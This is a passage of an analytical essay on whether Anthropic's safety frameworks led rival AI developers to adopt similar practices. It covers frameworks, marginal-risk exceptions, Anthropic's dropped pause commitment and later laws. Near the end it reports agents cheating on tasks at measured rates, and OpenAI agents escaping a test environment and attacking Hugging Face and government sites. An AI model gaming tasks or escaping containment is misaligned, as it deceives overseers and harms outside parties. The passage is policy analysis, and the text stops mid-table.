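Amodei's most specific evidence for competition comes from recruiting. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell rival companies why, and that the rivals then take more interest in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies. The timing makes this a doubtful explanation for OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2023 that it was developing one, less than two months after Anthropic published its own. In that time, several candidates would have had to choose Anthropic because of a new policy and tell OpenAI, and OpenAI's managers would have had to act on what they heard. Recruits could more easily have influenced how quickly OpenAI finished its framework, or Google DeepMind's decision to publish one in spring 2024.

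The best records are probably at the rival companies, because recruiters often note why a candidate declined an offer. If Amodei is right, notes from late 2023 and early 2024 should show candidates citing Anthropic's policy, and messages from recruiters to senior managers should predate the decision to write a framework. His account would look much weaker if candidates mostly cited pay, colleagues or computing power.

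Interviews could help too, as long as the interviewer doesn't bring up Anthropic first. Someone who helped draft OpenAI's framework could explain who proposed it, which documents the team read and which objections they had to overcome. Candidates are less reliable witnesses because Amodei asked them to give this message. Someone who joined Anthropic mainly for the money might also tell OpenAI it was for safety because that sounds more polite. A rival's recruiters presumably know this, so they may discount what they hear, or the company may publish a reassuring blog post without changing its practices.

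### The order of events

| Date | What happened | Months after Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy; METR describes such policies in general; the British government asks AI companies for their safety policies | 0 |
| October 2023 | OpenAI announces that it is developing a Preparedness Framework | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the framework | 3 |
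| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; 16 companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul | 8 |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework and xAI a draft, around the time of the Paris summit | 17 |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes its full framework | 23 |
| December 2025 | METR counts 12 companies with frameworks | 27 |

The order of events is compatible with Anthropic's claim, but the company has exaggerated how quickly others followed. In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months. But *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with frameworks in September 2024, a year after Anthropic's. Another 13 had promised to write one. More than half of the frameworks that existed in late 2025 dated from that year, according to the *International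 AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In February 2026, Anthropic made the narrower claim that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI did, but Google DeepMind took about eight months.

OpenAI certainly knew about Anthropic's policy. In an update for the British summit, OpenAI (2023) explained that it would not call its own policy a Responsible Scaling Policy because a model's capabilities can increase dramatically without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. It presumably expected readers to know the name. OpenAI also hadn't settled on a name. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, published the same month, it said it planned a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". This is weak evidence that OpenAI's work was at an early stage when Anthropic published its policy.

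The policy OpenAI published in December had the same basic logic as Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reports that OpenAI would score each model's risk in several categories as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below, and stop developing a model if it couldn't bring the risk below critical.

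But OpenAI already ran a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability and had reviewed GPT-4. OpenAI noted that this board had some of the features people associated with responsible scaling policies, although the board didn't decide which models to train. Anthropic's example may therefore have led OpenAI to extend and publish a practice it already had in part.

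### What the frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks on nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
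| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

None of the three elements that every company includes requires it to hold a model back. Conditions for halting development, which could prevent a launch, are less common. METR also records only whether an element is present, so a vague condition counts as much as a strict one.

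The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 include all nine elements. G42 is a technology company in Abu Dhabi that hardly competes with Anthropic for staff or customers. xAI competes with Anthropic directly, but its framework includes only six of the nine. Competition therefore doesn't explain the contents of the frameworks very well.

GovAI's researchers write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but they don't say which companies. The wording of the frameworks gives this claim only limited support. Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds for biological weapons in very similar terms, since both ask whether a model could help someone with only a basic technical background. But METR compared the 2025 versions, which both companies had revised several times by then, so either could have borrowed from the other. Microsoft rates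 capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI did in 2023. Microsoft may have copied OpenAI, since the two were close partners, but security experts have long used the same four levels to rate software flaws. None of the other companies that METR quotes on thresholds uses Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels".

The frameworks thus resemble each other more in structure than in vocabulary. This could be because the companies worked from a common outline, or because they copied Anthropic but didn't want to advertise a competitor's brand.

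### METR's part in the idea

A common outline did exist. The nonprofit evaluator METR was formerly called ARC Evals and belonged to the Alignment Research Center. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) credits it, and especially the researcher Paul Christiano, with first developing this type of policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and Anthropic thanked ARC Evals in its announcement for originating the approach.

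METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what a good policy should cover: which capabilities would be too dangerous to handle with current protections, what those protections are, how the developer tests for the capabilities, what it does if it finds them, and how others can check that it keeps its commitments. METR thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, so it was already trying to spread the idea when Anthropic published its policy.

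METR also had its own access to Anthropic's rivals, so it could have taken the idea to another developer if Anthropic had turned it down. It had tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it, to see whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. It has since run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its website. It also writes example frameworks and offers to talk with developers about theirs (METR's *Published company policies*).

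Anthropic's main contribution was to turn an outline into a policy that a company would sign. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Amodei said he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months and written several drafts from scratch, and that one of his co-founders had spent half of their time on it. Other developers could then read a finished example and point to it when colleagues objected that no company would accept such limits. This may have saved them months, but someone would very likely have written such a policy without Anthropic.

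### London, Seoul and Paris

The British government is another possible cause. In September 2023, its technology secretary asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before the summit. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas the government asked about. The first, "responsible capability scaling", is essentially what METR and Anthropic had proposed. Six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) answered by 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

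The British government's request probably did not cause Anthropic's policy, which Amodei had by then been drafting for months. It better explains OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI described in its reply as planned. But the request alone cannot explain why the companies published at such different times, since all six received it at around the same time. OpenAI published its framework within three months of Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed within eight months of Anthropic's, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon waited until February 2025.

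Competition with Anthropic could explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first to follow it in publishing safety frameworks. In 2023, they were probably its closest rivals in hiring researchers who worry about catastrophic risks. However, they also built some of the most capable models and already employed many such researchers, so they had their own reasons to move early. The order of adoption therefore supports Anthropic's claim only modestly.

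For the later group, the Seoul summit of May 2024 is the stronger explanation. The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to publish frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit and describes it as "in line with" the commitments it had signed. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a forum post from that week, predicted that several more companies would publish within days to look as if they were meeting the deadline. Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and G42 did publish within days, and because the prediction was made in advance, it is more convincing than an explanation found afterwards.

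This was mild coercion, since companies signed voluntarily and faced no penalty for missing the deadline. At least 8 of the 20 companies that had signed by December 2025 were missing from METR's list of published frameworks. Still, a public promise with a deadline seems to have led more companies to publish frameworks than Anthropic's example did in its first year.

Anthropic could still deserve indirect credit if its policy shaped the commitments the companies signed. OpenAI claims similar credit for its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a leading model" for addressing frontier risks. The framework had been public for five months when the companies signed, so it could have influenced them. OpenAI did not supply the central idea, which the British government had recommended in October 2023, two months before OpenAI published the framework. But OpenAI may have influenced the details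 or made the commitments easier for other companies to accept.

OpenAI said at the time that the commitments were in line with steps it had already taken. This suggests that its framework and Anthropic's may also have mattered because governments can more easily get companies to promise what they have mostly done already. The British and South Korean officials who negotiated the text could settle much of the dispute by publishing early drafts and the companies' comments on them. If the first draft came from METR's outline, neither company should get most of the credit.

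### From voluntary policy to law

METR and Anthropic hoped that company policies would lead to regulation. METR wanted them to be a testbed for later rules, and Amodei told the British summit that they were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Two years later, California and the EU adopted rules with much the same structure.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice, published two months earlier, define risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. In its first policy, Anthropic similarly promised to define each new safety level before its models reached the one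 below.

GovAI calls the company frameworks a foundation for both sets of rules and for New York's RAISE Act, and Anthropic also counts this as a success of its policy. The claim is plausible because legislators could require what leading developers already did. This made it harder for the industry to argue that the rules were unworkable, and legislators did not have to invent a system of thresholds themselves.

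Anthropic also supported the rules directly, by endorsing SB 53 shortly before the legislature passed it and by signing the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Google signed too. An endorsement from a company that would have to obey the law is useful to legislators, but it doesn't show that SB 53 would have failed without Anthropic's support.

METR's influence is again a rival explanation. METR wrote in its 2023 post that it had been consulting several parties, and it pointed to statements on responsible scaling by a California state senator, the British technology secretary and Anthropic. It also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees the Code. The idea could have reached both sets of rules through METR, with Anthropic's policy as the most visible proof that it was practical. Testimony from the people who drafted SB 53 and the Code would help show how much Anthropic's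 example mattered.

These laws have an advantage over voluntary adoption because they reach companies that would never have followed a competitor's example. However, SB 53 mostly lets each developer decide how strict its framework is, so a framework with much weaker thresholds than Anthropic's can still meet the publication requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written separate documents to comply with the new rules. OpenAI's, called the Frontier Governance Framework, covers both California's law and the EU's AI Act. The companies can now change their voluntary policies without necessarily changing the legal documents.

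The laws also make the race to the top harder to study. If a large developer publishes its first framework after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the obvious explanation is that the law required it. Evidence of Anthropic's influence would have to come from safeguards that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic says some companies have added filters against bioweapons misuse similar to its own. This could be better evidence than a published policy, because such filters cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, but Anthropic doesn't name the companies or say when they started.

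### System cards: a practice that Anthropic adopted

OpenAI has also influenced Anthropic. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new AI system, describing the system's tests, limitations and risks. OpenAI published one for DALL-E 2 in 2022, before Anthropic had a product, and another for GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists six more that it had published by early 2025. Anthropic at first called its reports model cards, then switched to OpenAI's term in 2025.

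OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 update that its system cards drew on earlier research on model and system cards. Outside researchers had the idea, and OpenAI applied it to its own products early on, much as Anthropic did with METR's idea. OpenAI's vocabulary may also have spread, since Meta now publishes "Safety & Preparedness Reports".

Amodei partly accepts this. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had often led the way, but added, "Sometimes they do something great and we follow them." In 2026, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. GovAI's researchers welcomed this promise as support for a race to the top.

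System cards support the idea that developers copy each other's safety practices, but they weaken the case that Anthropic in particular was necessary. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would still have published system cards and METR would still have promoted safety frameworks. A fair estimate of Anthropic's influence therefore compares the actual field with one that has somewhat fewer safety practices, or adopts them somewhat later, rather than one that has none.

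### The companies that did not follow

Critics of the race-to-the-top claim point out that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic. Meta took eight months to promise a framework and another nine to publish it, just before the deadline governments had set. During those nine months, that deadline probably mattered more than anything Anthropic did. AI also advanced considerably over the 17 months. GPT-4 was six months old when Anthropic published its policy, and by the time Meta published, OpenAI had released its first models trained to reason at length before answering.

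The critics' main objection, that pressure to improve does not bind everyone, is harder to answer. Customers may reward a company for fixing an unreliable model, and recruits may prefer a careful employer, but a developer can ignore both if it competes mainly on price or has other sources of staff. Critics therefore want competition among the best to be backed by laws that set a minimum standard for everyone. At the time of the Paris summit, Anthropic agreed that voluntary action is not enough and asked governments to enforce transparency about safety plans. Minimum standards can also have gaps. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, though the AI Act still applies to it.

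METR's December 2025 list contains no Chinese developer. One of the missing companies, Z.ai, had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu. In August 2026 it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which suggests that it had by then adopted a small part of more cautious developers' practice.

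## Whether copied commitments hold when they become costly

A company can publish a safety framework easily, but following it is harder when that means delaying a model or accepting lower sales while competitors carry on. Several companies have written exceptions for that situation, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it ever had to keep it. Less demanding safeguards have held up better, though unevenly.

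### Exceptions for careless competitors

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer judge its model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If one company's model already helps people make biological weapons, the reasoning goes, a second model with equally weak safeguards adds little danger. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the 13 frameworks published by October 2025. At least six of them (those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) stated or implied that other companies' models could affect which safeguards the company needed. The wording differs a lot:

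- **OpenAI (April 2025)** may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".
- **Anthropic (May 2025)** might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act, but not to stay above the other developer's level.
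- **Meta (February 2025)** put the comparison into the threshold itself. A model counts as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that once one such model is public, a second can hardly ever qualify.

These clauses spread much as the frameworks did. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. Anthropic broadened that exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind added a clause in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. If the order of events is evidence that Anthropic's example spreads safety rules, it is also evidence that its example spreads exceptions. METR had already suggested this kind of flexibility in its 2023 outline, so its influence is again a rival explanation. Google DeepMind removed the most explicit sentence from its clause in September 2025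 but kept some of the reasoning.

Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, but usually in a way that keeps standards up. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it should be allowed to be less careful because a competitor has caused more deaths.

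To use a marginal-risk clause correctly, a company has to know what a competitor's model can do, how well that model's safeguards work, and how lowering its own safeguards would change total risk. In May 2025 Anthropic could not say whether Claude Opus 4 had definitely crossed the relevant threshold. It would presumably find a competitor's model even harder to judge.

Total risk may also rise when the company judges its competitor correctly. Misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Accidents increase with the number of users. If a chatbot harms a fixed share of its vulnerable users, doubling its users doubles the harm, even if another company released a similar one first. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

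### How several companies can lower their safeguards in turn

In a hypothetical example, four companies' safeguards block between 80% and 95% of dangerous requests. A fifth company then releases an equally capable model that blocks only 40%. Under a rule like OpenAI's, each of the other four could lower its rate to 45% and still be more protective than the fifth, as long as it judged that total risk would not meaningfully increase. The rule keeps their safeguards above the fifth company's but lets them drop almost to its level.

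Misjudgement can produce a decline without any careless company. Suppose that two companies both block 80% of dangerous requests. Each underestimates the other by ten percentage points, because it cannot see all of the other's safeguards, and aims to stay five points above its estimate:

1. The first company thinks the second blocks 70%, and moves to 75%.
2. The second thinks the first blocks 65%, and moves to 70%.
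3. The first thinks the second blocks 60%, and moves to 65%.
4. The second thinks the first blocks 55%, and moves to 60%.

Both companies believe throughout that they are the more careful one.

Small increases in risk also compound. If every company considers it acceptable to raise total risk by less than 10%, six companies that each raise it by 8% will together raise it by 59%. Williams and colleagues call this gradual version a "boiling frog" dynamic and the sudden version a race to the bottom. They think either is plausible unless a regulator or another body monitors total risk.

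So far these are predictions. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause, so the first use should be visible if OpenAI keeps the clause. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

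In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training larger models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures they required. In March 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops this commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, protecting model weights against theft by the most capable governments is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, including its filters that block help with biological weapons.

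Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
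- **All relevant competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match their overall level of protection and delay if necessary.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is when Anthropic would lose the most by delaying, and possibly also when the danger would be greatest. Each promise also applies only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about other companies, so neither requires a delay when that evidence is uncertain.

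The first promise may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had met it. Anthropic has changed the threshold since February, but it still concerns a doubling of the pace of progress. Under the February wording, an imminent model of this kind would meet half of the first condition. The other half depends on competitors, and OpenAI nearly matched Claude Mythos within weeks in the spring. Anthropic could therefore reasonably conclude that it has no clear lead and need not delay.

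### What Anthropic offered instead

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also includes the remark. Anthropic's policy calls this a collective action problem. A company that stops alone bears all the disadvantages of stopping, while the risk from other companies' models remains.

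Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of document. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it must assess the overall risk from its models, including unreleased ones that pose significant extra risk. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the overall risk. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments.

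The policy also contains a procedure for marginal risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with competitors in deciding to go ahead, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must all approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also describe how its competitors' models compare with its own and what it has done to encourage regulation. This makes the exception harder to use quietly than under the earlier policies.

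Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish criticism of the report. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable and whether the omissions are significant, so it largely controls when the requirement applies.

The early record of these substitutes is fairly good. Anthropic published another *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and METR reviewed its section on automated research even though Anthropic did not think its models had crossed the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company also built an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons filters. The goal was for the system to match everything outside participants had found in the company's reward programme,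 and Anthropic reported reaching it in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and meeting it did not require the company to hold anything back.

Anthropic also revises the policy often. It published four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026. Frequent revision can correct mistakes quickly, but it makes each version a less reliable guide to what Anthropic will do a year later.

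### The argument over the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic and had helped METR develop the original idea, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that getting responsible companies to stop alone was never a core goal. The policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test rules that governments could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks.

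Anthropic's models became much harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons, which required work from many departments with other priorities. Karnofsky believes this would not have happened without something very like the company's old safety policy, though he is unsure that it was worth all the effort. If he is right, a commitment short of a pause can hold even when it takes a lot of work from teams with other priorities.

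The next level of safeguards called for protecting the models against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this within about two years without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it by a comparable amount. He also expected a long period in which Anthropic could neither show that the risk was low nor convince others that it was high. Anthropic had activated stricter protections against biological risks in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A pause during such a period might look like a false alarm, and some competitors would see it as an opportunity.

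The prospect of a pause also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that they had not reached the thresholds that would require one, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He expected more honest assessments once reaching a threshold no longer had such drastic consequences. The evidence since then is mixed. METR questioned Anthropic's conclusion that its July 2026 models were still below an early-warning threshold. In November, however, Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold, which was presumably easier to do than it would have been under a policy that required a pause.

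Critics mainly object that Anthropic benefited from a promise it did not keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had earlier dismissed doubts about when the company would pause and called the conditions very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He agrees with Karnofsky that the old policy was unworkable, but concludes that Anthropic should never have published it and should bear the consequences of breaking its word. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

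Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic can now be the first to cross a threshold in a close race. Under the old exception, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed the threshold, or was about to, without adequate protection. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to use it, and promises to admit he was wrong if it ever makes a long and costly pause.

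GovAI's researchers reacted negatively at first but became more positive as they studied the details. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would abandon under pressure. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without being as transparent. Karnofsky hopes other companies will adopt similar policies, arguing that none of them would pause alone for a significant time anyway.

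### Whether the claim rules this out

Anthropic changed its pause commitment because of what competitors were doing or might do. In this case, competitors influenced Anthropic instead of the other way round, which contradicts the race-to-the-top claim.

The old policy's exceptions do not save the claim. Anthropic broke the promise if it was unconditional, and if it always depended on what competitors did, it could not have shown them that a company can stop alone and survive. Karnofsky's own judgement that no frontier developer would pause alone for long also implies that the conditions for halting development in most other companies' frameworks have little force.

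The race-to-the-top claim could still be true of other practices. Anthropic kept its biological filters and began publishing more about its unreleased models, and competitors could copy both practices without losing their competitive position. But setting an example has not been enough to make developers keep their promises to stop, which matter most if a developer builds something that no available safeguard can make safe.

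The effect on competitors is not yet known. If they drop the conditions for halting development from their next frameworks and cite Anthropic's reasoning, Anthropic will have led them to weaken their commitments. If they keep the conditions and add reports like Anthropic's, the new policy could prove a better example than the old one.

### How well companies keep cheaper promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured compliance with an earlier set of eight commitments, which companies first made in 2023. It scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

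A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because it may have good security that it prefers not to describe. But competitors and customers cannot respond to safeguards they cannot see, so silence weakens the pressure that a race to the top depends on. The White House obtained the first of these promises before Anthropic published its policy, so the scores are weak evidence about Anthropic's influence. They are more useful as a rough guide to how far to trust a voluntary promise, and they suggest that compliance varies widely.

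The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers more recent practice. In the Winter 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies were in the D range. Five months earlier, Anthropic had the same grade, OpenAI had a C and Google DeepMind had a C−. Anthropic's two closest competitors had moved closer to it, as the race to the top predicts, but the change is small and the indicators were not identical. No company received more than a D for its plans to keep much more powerful AI under control. The institute campaigns for stronger limits on AI, so the differences between companies are probably more informative than the absolute grades.

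Even publishing a safety report on time has proved difficult when a company is in a hurry. Three cases from 2025 drew criticism:

- **Google** made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March and published its model card about three weeks later. It had described the first release as experimental.
- **OpenAI** released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model.
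- **xAI** launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later.

A late report is less serious than a missing safeguard, because the company may have done the tests in time. But a report is most useful to outsiders before millions of people start using the model, and a company gives up much less by publishing one than by delaying a launch. A company that launches a model before publishing its report gives little reason to expect that it would delay a launch for safety.

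Companies do sometimes accept larger costs. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, a substantial expense for a company short of chips. But OpenAI introduced it around the time of the Hugging Face breach, when its model was also nearing the hacking threshold. Both are more obvious reasons for the monitoring than Anthropic's example.

### Cheating as an outcome measure

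Frameworks and reports describe what companies intend, while the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) from the security startup Gray Swan measures how AI agents behave. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its tasks in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

Competition has clearly not brought all developers to a similar standard on this measure, since the best and worst of these models are far apart. Anthropic is also not the leader, as its model cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's. The test had only 25 scenarios, though, and a different selection could change that ratio considerably.

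The results don't show whether developers are converging, because convergence is a change over time. The gap between the best and worst of these four companies' models is now 50 percentage points. Hypothetically, if the cheating rates of their previous models had ranged from 5% to 90%, the gap would have shrunk from 85 points, but if they had ranged from 5% to 20%, it would have grown from 15. Gray Swan could settle this by running the same scenarios on older models and repeating them on new ones.

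In the tracker, the gap between Google's own models was also larger than the gap between most companies. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. It cheated more than Grok 4.7 too, although Google's framework is more complete than xAI's. This is not very surprising, since the frameworks cover catastrophic risks, not everyday cheating, but it means a company's framework is a poor guide to how its models behave on everyday work.

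A trend towards less cheating would not by itself confirm the race to the top either. Customers dislike agents that fake their results, so developers have a commercial reason to fix the problem whatever Anthropic does. Evidence of Anthropic's influence would have to be more specific, such as a competitor whose models began cheating less soon after it adopted a training method Anthropic had published.

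### Amodei's decisions and Calvin's criticisms

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things about Anthropic that seemed hard to reconcile with its stated concern for safety. Amodei answered on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes both lists. The table arranges the items by how each could affect competitors.

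| Possible effect on competitors | Amodei's costly decisions | Calvin's criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes the rules they face** | Supporting California's SB 53; supporting export controls; publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Drafting a federal bill that would override parts of state law; telling Congress that its models' hacking incidents came from a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals |
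| **Gives them a practice to copy** | Strict biological safeguards; delaying Mythos; detailed reports and system cards | Dropping the pause commitment; writing a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules for internal use |
| **Leaves them business** | Refusing the Pentagon's terms; refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | None |
| **Puts pressure on their speed** | None | Designing its own chips; $500 billion in computing deals; letting Claude lead 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on faster AI research; saying that "you can't do safety from second place" |
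| **Little direct effect** | Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | None |

Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices, but it contains much less evidence that competitors respond. The main exception is SB 53, which legally binds competitors. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version when supporting regulation was politically risky. However, the draft bill on Calvin's list would have replaced some state protections with federal rules, and Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than passing no bill.

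The biological safeguards show how a costly practice can spread only partially. Constantin reports that, according to Amodei, competitors sometimes use the strictness of these safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic. This supports his claim that the safeguards are costly and suggests that some competitors see looser ones as an advantage, even though others have added similar filters.

Calvin's criticisms have more to do with competitors than Amodei acknowledged in his answer. Amodei called the chips, the computing deals and the spending on AI research ordinary business that predated the employees' July call for a common pace. That may answer a charge of hypocrisy, but such investments can put pressure on OpenAI and Google regardless of when Anthropic made them. He defended the new scaling policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could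 have better handled the letter to Congress, the remark about second place and the draft bill.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest test of what a competitor does when Anthropic gives up business to keep a commitment. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks hours later. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. Consumers seem to have rewarded Anthropic, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days. The market pressure that Amodei describes therefore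 existed but didn't stop OpenAI from taking the contract.

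## Outside evaluators and training pauses in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. Although OpenAI had earlier taken military business that Anthropic had refused, Altman matched his promise the same day. By the end of November, both companies had also held back training and proposed limits for the whole industry.

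These weeks come closer than any other period to testing whether developers copy each other's safety practices, because the steps were costly and have exact dates. But a series of accidents, public alarm and an agreement with the White House also occurred in this period, and any of them could have led both companies to act at the same time.

### Who moved first

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the pause to July, so OpenAI may have paused weeks before the announcement. Other developers, including Anthropic, also disclosed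 incidents.

| Date (2026) | Step | Who moved first | Whom the company named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its first pause | OpenAI | No rival to name |
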